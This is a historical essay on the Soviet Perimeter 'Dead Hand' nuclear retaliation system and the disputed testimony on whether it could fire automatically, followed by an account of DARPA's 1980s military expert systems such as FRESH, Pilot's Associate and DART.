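The command rockets had to survive the first strike. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said that the command rockets' silos could withstand 3,412 pounds per square inch. That was more than twice the figure he gave for other Soviet missile silos, and 17 times what American planners had specified for the Super Combat Centers, which were never built.

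Accounts differ on what happened if nobody sent an order. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, Perimeter would check whether its link to the General Staff still worked. If the link worked and there were no further signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that somebody was alive to give orders.

The 2001 chapter describes an earlier plan with the opposite default. Once a leader had activated the system, it would launch the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. Leaders could have overridden the system, but after activation it would not have needed a human to approve the launch. A broken line could have blocked the order to stop just as easily as an order to launch. Soviet planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to halt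 it.

### Who said it could fire by itself?

Much of the testimony comes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the American researcher John Hines and his colleagues conducted for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interview records. The National Security Archive published them with a commentary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). The table lists testimony from four of these officials and from Yarynich, who wrote about the system himself.

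| Witness | Access | When | Could it fire without a crew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | December 1992 | Yes, once switched on in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute, who said that he and his staff designed the sensor trigger | September 1993 | No, the military rejected the trigger |
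| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | 1990s | No, work on such systems stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department | 1990s | Yes, once the leaders had unblocked it |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter itself | From 1994 | No, a crew had to launch the rockets |

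Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other. Korobushin told Hines that a system was in place to launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, and nobody would need to push a button. Nine months later, Surikov told Hines that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved the trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently while chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

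Surikov is more convincing. A designer has little reason to say that the military rejected his work if it was in service. Korobushin brought up the system to show that American plans to attack Soviet leaders would have been futile, which gave him a reason to make it sound certain. The surviving record of his interview is also a summary made from notes, and it switches between what the system can do now and what "would have" triggered it. He may have been describing the design rather than equipment in service.

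A Central Committee document from 1985 supports Surikov. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, Podvig concluded in a 2006 analysis of the document that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system, which senior officials could activate during a crisis, but had never built it. Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that the document's writer complained that the proposal was getting too little attention. The writer would hardly have needed to complain if the military had already been operating such a system. The document was also written at the time, whereas the interviews rely on memories from years later.

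Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and Pentagon official, brought the Dead Hand to wide public attention in the *New York Times* in October 1993. According to *The Independent*, he claimed that a coded instruction from the Kremlin would activate a bunker south of Moscow, and sensors would then check for signs of a nuclear attack. Other specialists thought this unlikely but possible. Burr and Savranskaya list Blair and the military analyst Steven Zaloga among those who held that Perimeter entered service with an automatic trigger. Yarynich replied to Blair in the *New York Times* a few months later, stressing the system's safety catch. Hoffman also concluded that the planners had considered full automation but dropped it, leaving a crew with a checklist of three conditions.

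These writers did not work independently. The 2001 chapter took most of its account of Soviet command and control from a book by Blair, and some of the rest from Yarynich and Zaloga. Several books that agree may therefore rely on the same few people.

Podvig's position has also become less absolute. In the 2001 chapter, he concluded that the Soviet Union had never deployed Perimeter in a form that allowed automatic launch. In his 2025 paper, he claimed only that the command system never operated in an automatic mode, and in 2026 he wrote that the capability had existed in the 1980s. The two later claims are compatible, because engineers can build an automatic mode that commanders never use. They would also explain part of what Korobushin said. The Soviet Union probably kept a crew in Perimeter and had some means of operating without one, but there is no good evidence that it ever put the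 automatic mode into operation.

### Could it have made leaders more cautious?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions by the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who hears that missiles will land in 15 minutes, and who expects to die when they do, has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter, the leader could give permission and wait. The bunker crew could retaliate after the leader's death if the warning was true, while a false warning would lead to no explosions and therefore no launch. Podvig similarly argues that the Soviet command system as a whole let leaders put off the decision until they had positive confirmation of an attack.

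The argument works only if leaders trusted the system, and some of the people who knew it best suggested they did not. Surikov told Hines that truly knowledgeable leaders doubted that Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Korobushin said his main aim had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Radars would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. He reckoned this left enough time even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide.

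Podvig disagrees with Korobushin about Soviet strategy, arguing that the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to make launch on warning sensible and that its satellites added little time. Even if he is right, nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever held back because of Perimeter. The system entered service more than a year after the alarms and tensions of 1983, and relations with the United States improved soon afterwards.

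Secrecy was a serious weakness if the system was meant to deter the United States, because an American president planning to kill the Soviet leadership could not be deterred by a system he had never heard of. The automatic version that officials discussed in the 1980s would have avoided this problem, because the Soviet Union would have told its adversary when it switched the system on. In practice, according to Podvig, Soviet leaders made no attempt to explain their command procedures to the Americans. This objection only partly weakens Yarynich's argument, since a Soviet leader could feel less pressure to launch even if no one in Washington knew about the system.

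Waiting also carried a risk, because a leader who issued the preliminary command on a false warning would have removed the first barrier to retaliation, leaving only the remaining safeguards to prevent a launch. The threshold for issuing the command was not very high, since it did not launch anything. The designers of the wider command system required the chance of an unauthorised launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but such a figure covers only the failures that designers think of. According to Yarynich's 2003 book on nuclear command, the rocket forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error.

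Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off. Korobushin replied that it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis. Leaving it off removes the danger in peacetime but not in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most. Combining several kinds of sensor helps, because an earthquake does not produce the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion. But an accident with a Soviet warhead could produce all of these signals.

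A single bomb on Moscow might also have met two of the conditions at once, by registering as a nuclear explosion and cutting the lines to the leaders. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. With the leaders dead, the bunker crew would have had to make that judgment. An automatic system could have made it only if its programmers had set a suitable threshold years before.

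The bunker crew would have been badly placed to judge whether an attack had really happened. Petrov could check the satellite warning against telescopes and radars and telephone his commanders. The crew would have received authority to launch only after losing contact with the people who might correct them, and most of what they knew would have come from the same equipment that had checked the conditions. How much freedom they had to refuse is still unknown. They might have hesitated to kill millions of people when retaliation could no longer save their own country, but officers trained to follow a checklist might also have launched without much thought.

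### The American rocket system

The United States had command rockets too. The encyclopedia article *Dead Hand* likens Perimeter to the American Emergency Rocket Communications System. In its later form, the American system used a small number of Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If ordered, a launch crew would have loaded a coded message and fired a missile, which would then have broadcast the message for up to half an hour to bombers, missile crews and other nuclear forces. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

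Both countries wanted to be able to send a launch order when normal communications had failed. The American rockets sent it to missile crews, who still had to check the codes and turn their launch keys. Perimeter's signal could launch a silo missile directly, even if the local crew was dead, but this removed the crew's chance to notice that something was wrong. The American system also had no sensors that could transfer authority to a bunker crew when the leaders stopped answering.

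Korobushin told Hines that Soviet engineers had developed a similar but better system in 1977, after the Americans introduced flying command posts that used the President's recorded voice. He called the American system "L-492", but the American rocket system's programme number was 494L, so he may have been confusing the rockets with the aircraft. The United States had aircraft that could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground crews were dead, but officers on board had to carry out the launch.

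### The bunker in the Urals

Perimeter outlasted the Soviet Union. Adevărul reports that General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was on combat duty. He described it as a way to reach launchers that could not receive a launch order by other means. By then its command rockets had changed from modified SS-17 and SS-20 missiles to modified SS-25s. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, publicly reminded the country's opponents of the Dead Hand.

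In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian organisation, published an investigation of Object 1335, an underground command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on millions of procurement records. The Insider's summary lists about 20,000 tonnes of steel, at least 24 underground chambers, and some 2.5 kilometres between the main and emergency exits. Contractors used 361 kilometres of cable in 2020 alone. A Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.

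The investigation found good evidence of a large upgrade, but "reactivated" is probably the wrong word. Podvig argues that Russia never switched the system off, and that Object 1335 is only one of several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft. He points to a poster found by the Dossier Center that gives a history of the military unit at the site. Planners first proposed a command post of this kind between 1975 and 1980, and construction began in 1982. They chose the mountain partly because radio signals could pass through its rock.

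Russian officials and media have been much more open about this than their Soviet predecessors. Inshe TV's *What Is Putin's "Dead Hand"?* (2026) reports that President Putin told military commanders in November 2020 about work on an absolutely protected command post for the nuclear forces. After the investigation appeared, Tyulyubaeva's *Expert Khodarenok Explains the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System* (2026) reported for a state broadcaster that Perimeter would ensure retaliation even if an enemy had paralysed the leadership. An attacker today could therefore take the system into account, although Russia has not published the exact conditions for a launch.

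It is less clear why Russia spent so much on the site. Esina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised Its Perimeter Retaliatory Strike System*, a report in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities, and a Norwegian specialist, who mentions the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. But the purchases date from 2018 to 2024, so the strikes in Iran, which took place in June 2025, cannot explain the original decision. Podvig sees no sign of new fears, because any country with nuclear forces wants a command system that can survive an attack.

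The upgrade has also reopened the question of automatic firing. TSN's *Putin's "Dead Hand"* traces the upgrade to a secret decree of 2005 and says that retired Major General Viktor Khalin, who had helped create the Soviet system, led the work. Khalin has written that the new equipment can operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, machines carry out part of the procedure and an operator confirms the launch. In automatic mode, the procedure can continue without a further command once the leaders have activated it. Khalin had direct access to the project but also a reason to praise it, and he did not show that Russia keeps the equipment in automatic mode.

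Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a machine takes the last step. If the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, an officer who turns a key does little that a wire could not. He is more worried about automation at the start, when computers and officers assess the warning data and the leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Russia's published nuclear doctrine has become less reassuring on this point since 2020, when it began listing reliable data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its leaders have thus formally kept the option of firing before any sensor in Perimeter detects an explosion.

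## How was an expert system meant to help command a battle?

The crew in Perimeter's bunker would have worked from a checklist of three conditions. An expert system works through a much longer list of if-then rules, and the conclusion of one rule can become a condition of the next. In the 1980s DARPA wanted to use such programs to help commanders work out what an enemy was doing and decide how to respond.

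### How the rules work

In the 1960s Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University built DENDRAL, which many people regard as the first expert system. It worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, the group interviewed the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the head of Stanford's mass spectrometry laboratory about how they solved such problems, then turned the answers into rules. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depended on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge it contained.

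An expert system keeps this knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge base holds the rules and the facts of the case. The program, or inference engine, looks for a rule whose "if" part matches the facts. That rule "fires", adding its conclusion to the facts, which may allow another rule to fire. This is forward chaining. In backward chaining, the program starts with a question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. It finds the rules that could answer the question, then looks for the facts those rules need.

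Experts' rules usually have exceptions, so many systems give each rule a confidence figure. In MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, a figure of 1 meant complete confidence. If a fact was uncertain, the program multiplied its figure by the rule's figure. If two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the gap between the first rule's figure and 1. Figures of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 plus half of the remaining 0.4, or 0.8.

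An invented system for an aircraft carrier might have these five rules:

| Rule | If | Then | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft sends no friendly identification signal and matches no flight plan | It is hostile | 0.6 |
| 2 | The aircraft is flying towards the carrier below 500 feet | It is hostile | 0.5 |
| 3 | The aircraft is hostile and faster than 400 knots | It is attacking | 0.9 |
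| 4 | An attacker is more than 40 miles away | Send fighters | 1.0 |
| 5 | An attacker is 40 miles away or closer | Prepare the missiles | 1.0 |

A radar plane reports an aircraft 60 miles from the carrier, flying towards it at 450 knots and an altitude of 300 feet. The aircraft sends no identification signal and matches no flight plan. Rules 1 and 2 apply, and together they give a confidence of 0.8 that it is hostile. Rule 3 combines that conclusion with the aircraft's speed and gives a confidence of 0.72 that it is attacking. Because the aircraft is still 60 miles away, rule 4 applies and the screen displays a suggestion to send fighters. If an officer asks why, the program can list the four rules and the facts that triggered them.

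The program would reach the same conclusion if the aircraft were one of the carrier's own. Damage might have knocked out its radio, identification signal and navigation equipment, and the pilot might have descended below the clouds to look for the ship. The program's explanation would still describe its rules correctly, but its conclusion would be wrong. The figure of 0.72 would also be misleading, because the formula treats the silence and the low height as independent evidence, when the same damage caused both. An officer who knew that a plane was overdue might guess what had happened, but the program has no rule about overdue planes.

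The program could also miss a real attack. An enemy aircraft flying high along an airliner's route, at the time given in the airliner's flight plan, would not trigger any of the five rules.

Adding a rule is easy once somebody has noticed such a gap, but finding the gaps is much harder. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, a collection of trade-press reports, quotes Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. McCown wrote that the system could not deal with new information unless the rules explicitly represented it, however similar it was to something the system already covered. Experts and programmers would have to update the rules continually, which McCown thought unacceptable in a rapidly changing world.

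### DARPA's plan of October 1983

DARPA's Strategic Computing plan proposed spending about $600 million over five years, including $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third. Only $6 million of the first year's money was for military applications. Most of the rest was for computing research and the equipment and services that researchers needed.

The plan had one application for each of the main services. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself across country, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots called the Pilot's Associate, and the Navy a battle-management system for a carrier and its escorts. Roland and Shiman trace this list to a disagreement inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to advance the technology broadly and let uses emerge, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on concrete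 products he could describe to Congress.

One radar had lost four aircraft when they suddenly split up. DARPA expected expert systems to adapt more easily than that radar, because people could quickly change the systems' rules. This ability would have shortened the repair, but the radar would still have lost the aircraft the first time, and somebody would still have had to understand why.

The system for the carrier group was to work with its commander in this order:

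1. It would display the enemy's forces, the commander's own forces, the weather and the existing plans.
2. It would list what the enemy might intend, in order of likelihood, and give its reasons.
3. It would generate possible courses of action from past experience and what it knew of both sides.
4. It would run a very fast simulation of each course and predict the outcome.
5. It would rank the outcomes by how well they protected the group, how much they damaged the enemy and whether they fitted the rules of engagement, and explain the ranking.
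6. The commander would choose a course of action.
7. It would write the operation plan and send it out.
8. It would compare events with the simulation and warn the commander if the plan needed to change.

After each phase of the battle, the system would also revise its own rules in the light of the results.

The commander would still have made the decision, but the computer would have prepared almost everything he used to make it, applying the same rules about the enemy at several steps. If no rule covered the possibility that four aircraft flying together might suddenly split up, the system would not have listed that tactic among the enemy's possible intentions, and the simulated enemy would not have used it. The system could then have ranked first a plan that had no defence against the tactic, and clearly explained the ranking. Comparing events with the simulation might have revealed the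 mistake, but only after the battle had begun.

By the plan's estimate, the carrier system would need about 20,000 rules and a computer that could carry out 10 billion instructions a second. It needed that speed because applying a single rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. Understanding the commander's questions in ordinary English would take another billion instructions a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules on average, and the most powerful conventional computers carried out 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

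Writing the rules might have been harder than building the computer. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken about 20 person-years of work. At that rate, 20,000 rules would have taken more than 800 person-years, although better tools had since become available. DARPA said the most time-consuming part of building an expert system was getting knowledge out of experts and into a usable form.

A panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon supported DARPA's choice of applications but thought the step from laboratory to battlefield would be very large. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) compared a laboratory demonstration, with 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death use that needed 10,000 rules and an answer in one second. It warned that working out the rules might cost more than everything else combined. Lederberg, whose own reasoning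 had gone into DENDRAL, chaired the panel. Its members could not agree on how soon any of the applications would be ready.

### FRESH and the Pacific Fleet

DARPA and the Navy divided the naval work into two projects, one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and the other for a ship at sea. The headquarters project, Fleet Command Center Battle Management, was to have five expert systems that worked together. The first was the Force Requirements Expert System, or FRESH.

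FRESH tracked whether ships were ready for duty and helped the staff decide where to send them. If a destroyer's engine failed, for example, the staff needed a replacement that was close enough, had the right equipment and could leave its current task. Moving that ship might leave a gap in an exercise or delay its own repairs. *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988), a naval officer's thesis, describes how the program suggested replacements and showed what else a change would affect. FRESH also drew up schedules covering five years.

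Texas Instruments and a smaller company, BTG, built the system, at a cost of about $10 million. They tested it in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters that received the same data. According to the Good Science Project's online history of the programme, the developers isolated this room so that a mistake could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried each version, and the developers changed it in response to their comments.

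The first prototype arrived in June 1986, and DARPA and the Navy saw a demonstration two months later. A separate program, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, let staff ask questions in their usual naval language. By 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, FRESH did work in 90 minutes that normally took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy routinely used it to monitor the readiness of its Pacific ships.

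Users reacted well. Chuck Deleot, a civilian official who oversaw the project for the fleet, told Marsh's publication, "We're happy with what we are getting". Sherwood watched the staff use FRESH to deal with breakdowns in minutes, work that had previously taken several hours. He did not set out to measure whether its recommendations were better than the staff's, so his evidence is about speed. He was studying how to adapt the system for the Atlantic Fleet, which still made its schedules by hand.

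Sherwood thought the program had to explain its recommendations, because no senior officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing the reasoning behind it. FRESH's explanations were fairly easy to check. If the program rejected a ship because of broken sonar, an officer could telephone the ship to confirm this.

Scheduling had other advantages for an expert system that estimating an enemy's intentions lacked. The Navy knew the location and condition of its own ships, and their crews were not trying to deceive the computer. The staff usually had time to reject a bad suggestion, although Sherwood warned that sending the wrong ships could still cost lives in wartime.

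The parts of the headquarters project most like the 1983 design were much further behind. Work on CASES, which was to help the fleet's commander simulate and compare campaign strategies, began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three expert systems did not start until the following year. DARPA had therefore shown that an expert system could help a headquarters manage its ships, but not yet that one could help it plan against an enemy.

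The Navy began a more direct test at sea early in 1986, when it installed the Combat Action Team, an expert system from Carnegie Mellon University, on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. After exercises that May, the Navy concluded that the system was useful, and an improved version went on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. It was fast enough to help plan the next day's operations, but it could not keep up with events as they happened, such as the approach of an aircraft a few minutes away.

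Secrecy made the system harder to improve. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearances, and some did not want them, so they could not see the classified knowledge whose quality, by Feigenbaum's reasoning, mattered most. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added this knowledge and then removed it before returning the system. The researchers had to invent data and guess what the real rules looked like.

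The Good Science Project concludes that the naval projects clearly met their short-term goals. Its account draws heavily on Roland and Shiman, so it adds little independent evidence. The conclusion is reasonable for FRESH, because the Navy used it regularly. It is less convincing for the carrier system, which could not work at the speed of a battle and so was of limited help in commanding one.

### AirLand Battle Management

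The Army agreed in 1985 to share the cost of a similar project, AirLand Battle Management, named after the Army's doctrine for fighting in Europe. A corps, a formation of several divisions, needed about three days to prepare a battle plan. DARPA aimed to cut this to two hours.

The planning software was to combine three expert systems, one each for the movements of a corps, the movements of a division, and the corps' artillery support. These plans depended on each other. If the corps moved a division to another road, for example, the guns supporting it might no longer be in range. A fast planner could have given the staff time to compare several sets of plans, whereas three days of manual work might have left time for only one.

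DARPA asked companies for proposals in January 1986 and had chosen four contractors by the autumn. The Army set up groups at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and elsewhere to collect knowledge from its specialists, and soldiers tested prototypes as soon as they were ready. The 9th Infantry Division was enthusiastic about one prototype, MITRE's ANALYST. In the autumn of 1987, the developers demonstrated a program that could handle vague questions in English.

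These results were encouraging, but they were for separate parts of the system. Praise for ANALYST could not show whether a whole corps staff would produce better plans in two hours than in three days. Cuts to DARPA's budget in 1986 left the battle-management projects without some of the fast parallel computers they had expected. AirLand Battle Management was still part of DARPA's programme in mid-1988, after the agency had dropped the self-driving vehicle.

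A separate Army project ran into the problem of judging unfamiliar battles. The Army Signals Warfare Center wanted an expert system that could assess a situation in any terrain and against any kind of force. Marsh reports that the specification gave Roman legions and "Star Wars" forces as examples. A rule about tanks and roads would have been useless against a legion, though an experienced officer might have recognized the legion's attempt to surround its enemy. The center dismissed its first two contractors for lack of progress and invited new bids.

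DARPA also hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general tools that could support expert systems in many fields, so that developers would only have to add the knowledge for each task. Both companies produced useful software, but neither delivered the universal tool DARPA had hoped for. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through any general principle of intelligence. If he was right, success in scheduling ships gave little reason to expect success in planning a land battle.

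### Doubts about machines in command

Some potential users had doubts. John Darrah, chief scientist of the Air Force Space Command, told Marsh's publication that the command would be "very cautious" about using artificial intelligence for missile warning. He thought the human brain was still best at recognising the patterns that warning officers looked for.

The Air Force Institute of Technology had already built an experimental system, SENTINEL, for such officers. Completed in October 1985, it used 800 rules to classify a missile launch as a test, an attack or unresolved. It reduced a series of intelligence reports to a few indicators, such as a condition of red, yellow or green. This would have lightened the officers' work, but a single colour could also have hidden the kind of disagreement that helped officers reject the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. SENTINEL could explain its conclusions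 in several layers of detail, so an officer with time to look might still have found the disagreement.

Another worry was that people would stop practising the judgment they needed to check the machine. Robert McArthur, a consultant who built expert systems, warned that workers might expect the program to think for them and so lose their own expertise. FRESH could have had this effect over several years, because an officer who had never made a schedule by hand would have been less likely to notice a strange one.

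Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions at a Xerox laboratory in California in 1981, wanted to stop such systems from being built. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE early in his career. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), the group's central technical argument was that nobody should develop software for Strategic Computing and SDI because it was likely to contain errors.

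The group also warned that the programme might lead to "killer robots", and asked how a machine would recognise friendly soldiers, or women and children, in its path. They feared that a self-driving vehicle designed for reconnaissance would eventually carry weapons, and that research on chips or software would contribute to such weapons whatever the researchers intended.

DARPA's case for the programme rested on the technology that these critics distrusted. Cooper told Congress in June 1983 that existing supercomputers were built for numerical calculation, for which the armed forces had little use. He wanted machines that could reason with symbols and finally deliver what artificial intelligence had promised. Ornstein thought the field had been "full of false promises and hype". DARPA's design for the carrier group left the choice of action to the commander, which partly met the objection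 to machines taking decisions. The objection about errors remained, since a commander could choose badly from a faulty list of options.

Cooper's Senate testimony on missile defence did not reassure the critics. When two senators asked whether a President could make an informed decision in the short time available, he dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused one of them, Joseph Biden, of turning the hearing into a carnival.

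Roland and Shiman give good reasons to doubt that Strategic Computing was a way of hiding part of the cost of SDI, which many people suspected. Cooper did not expect SDI's technologies to succeed in his lifetime, and he moved as many of them as he could out of DARPA. The two programmes became closer later, when SDI's managers paid for some of the computer research that DARPA could no longer afford.

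Some of the research did lead where the critics had predicted. In 1986 DARPA added a "smart weapons" project to the programme, with plans for an unmanned aircraft that could find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications work, said the aircraft might use very general instructions to identify the most likely places to look for enemy tanks. It was to build on DARPA's work on the self-driving vehicle.

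The battle-management systems that the Navy used were much less alarming. FRESH controlled no weapons, and its users had time to compare its advice with what they knew about their own ships and catch errors before acting on it.

Missile defence, which DARPA expected to be almost wholly automatic, would allow no such time. DARPA's plan listed it as a possible use for the carrier system's technology, but warned that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. Expert systems were least reliable in situations their designers had not foreseen, and nobody had fought a nuclear missile battle from which to learn the rules.

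## Which military AI projects of the early 1990s worked?

Most expert systems of the 1980s never got beyond the laboratory. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, sorted a published catalogue of 179 systems by how far each had progressed. About half were research prototypes, another 30 percent were demonstration models, and only nine were on the market. By that standard, a military project that reached regular use did well.

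### Pilot's Associate

DARPA's Strategic Computing plan had promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), a paper from early in the project, describes a network of expert systems that would help the pilot manage information and control the aircraft. DARPA also wanted to use the project to test its research on speech recognition and parallel computers.

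Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, divide the system into two programs for assessment, two for planning and one for dealing with the pilot. Captain Banks was the project's chief engineer at the Air Force and Major Lizza its manager. The five programs had these jobs:

- **System status** monitored the aircraft's own equipment.
- **Situation assessment** followed other aircraft and threats.
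- **Mission planning** worked out the route and revised it.
- **Tactics** proposed responses to immediate threats.
- **The pilot interface** chose what to display and took the pilot's commands.

If a fuel valve sticks, the status program detects the fault and works out how much fuel is still usable. The mission planner finds a shorter way home, the assessment program checks it for enemy radars, and the interface shows the pilot the new route.

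However, each program had its own objective, and according to the Good Science Project they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. If a missile appeared on the way home, the mission planner might recommend saving fuel while the tactics program recommended a hard turn at full power.

Lockheed's engineers tried to resolve such conflicts by inferring what the pilot wanted. Their "plan and goal graph" linked actions to the plans they might belong to, and plans to the goals they might serve. If the pilot turned away from the missile and opened the throttle, the program could trace those actions to the goal of evading it. The interface could then put the tactical advice first and hold back the advice about fuel. But the same actions might begin an attack on another aircraft, and a wrong guess could hide the information the pilot needed most.

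DARPA awarded the main contracts in 1986. Lockheed received $13.2 million to develop a version for air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million to develop one for attacking ground targets. Each company agreed to pay half the development costs, hoping for an advantage in bidding to build the Advanced Tactical Fighter.

The first results from simulators were encouraging. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes four prototypes from Boeing that ran both on their own and connected to a flight simulator. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evading an attack and released flares. It took three hours to process half an hour of flight, but DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster computers by about 1990. The Air Force was pleased enough to aim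 for a system that could help fly real missions within three years. In the second demonstration in November 1989, the system also reasoned from imperfect sensor data.

The software only advised the pilot on how to evade the attack, but it released the flares itself. Flares draw heat-seeking missiles away from the aircraft but are useless if released a few seconds late, so in a real fight the pilot would have had to approve their use beforehand. A mistaken release would have wasted flares and might have given away the aircraft's position, which is less serious than a mistaken missile launch that could have killed a friendly crew. The planned vocabulary of about 50 spoken commands included orders such as "Fire!", which suggests the designers expected the pilot to decide on each shot.

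By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit. It could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the aircraft's relative positions afterwards. An enemy who turns sharply may be running away or trying to get behind the fighter, and a tactics program that confuses the two will recommend the wrong response. Banks and Lizza wrote that the project "often needed nonexistent technology". They wanted better methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling the pilot.

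Testing was also a problem. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes how Lockheed's team tried to bring testing and design closer together, but Banks and Lizza said that techniques for checking such systems were still lacking. Five programs that each worked well alone could give bad advice together, and the engineers could not simulate every fight in which that might happen.

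Banks and Lizza argued that the project had served its purpose by showing researchers which gaps to fill. This is a fair defence of it as research, but the Air Force also wanted a system its pilots could use, and no fighter carried it as designed. The Army later developed a helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to provide smarts for helicopter program* (1999) describes this version as one of the Army's largest technology demonstration projects, so the idea was still being demonstrated more than ten years after Lockheed's first simulation.

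### DART and the move to Saudi Arabia

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began sending forces to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. Ted Kral, a manager at the computer research company BBN, proposed a program to help plan the movement of people and equipment from Europe. According to Hedberg (2002), the developers built the program, called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), in ten weeks and installed it midway through the operation.

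A deployment plan is a very long list of units and their equipment, with the place each starts from, where it must go and when it must arrive. Every line can look reasonable while the plan as a whole is impossible, because too many units need the same ships or the same port in the same week. DART helped planners find and fix such problems in four steps:

1. The planner called up the list from a database and could change a unit's details or its route.
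2. The planner entered the ships and aircraft available, and could treat several ports as one to keep the problem simple.
3. A simulation called RAPIDSIM moved the units through the plan.
4. The planner examined the results, changed the plan and ran the simulation again.

If a tank battalion arrived a week late in the simulation, for example, the planner could try sending it through another port, adding ships or delaying a less urgent unit. Hedberg reports that a run with DART took minutes instead of hours or days. Planners could therefore compare many versions in an afternoon, when before they might have settled for the first plan that worked.

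A planner chose each change in DART, commanders still had to approve the move, and the system could not order a ship to sail. Much of the software was conventional, including a database, editing screens and a simulation. AI research contributed to DART's planning methods, but much of the benefit probably came from connecting these tools so that people could use them together.

### Did DART repay DARPA's investment in AI?

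DART is best known for the claim that it repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. The claim comes from Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time. In Hedberg's account of it, DART paid back 30 years of investment in a few months.

The claim changed as others repeated it. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), a Commerce Department report, said that DART had "reportedly more than offset" the agency's AI spending over 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited that report but left out "reportedly" and extended the claim to all US government spending on AI. Roland and Shiman repeated a much smaller claim, that DART was worth what Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

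Neither Tate nor the Commerce Department's summary gives a figure for the money DART saved. The Defense Department was spending about $125 million a year on AI research in the early 1990s, so the savings would probably have had to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. To show savings that large, somebody would have had to estimate what the same deployment would have cost without DART. Better plans might have meant fewer half-empty ships, but finishing a plan sooner does not by itself save that much. Planners also received DART when Desert Shield was well under way, and they used it for movements from Europe, while many of the American forces came from the United States.

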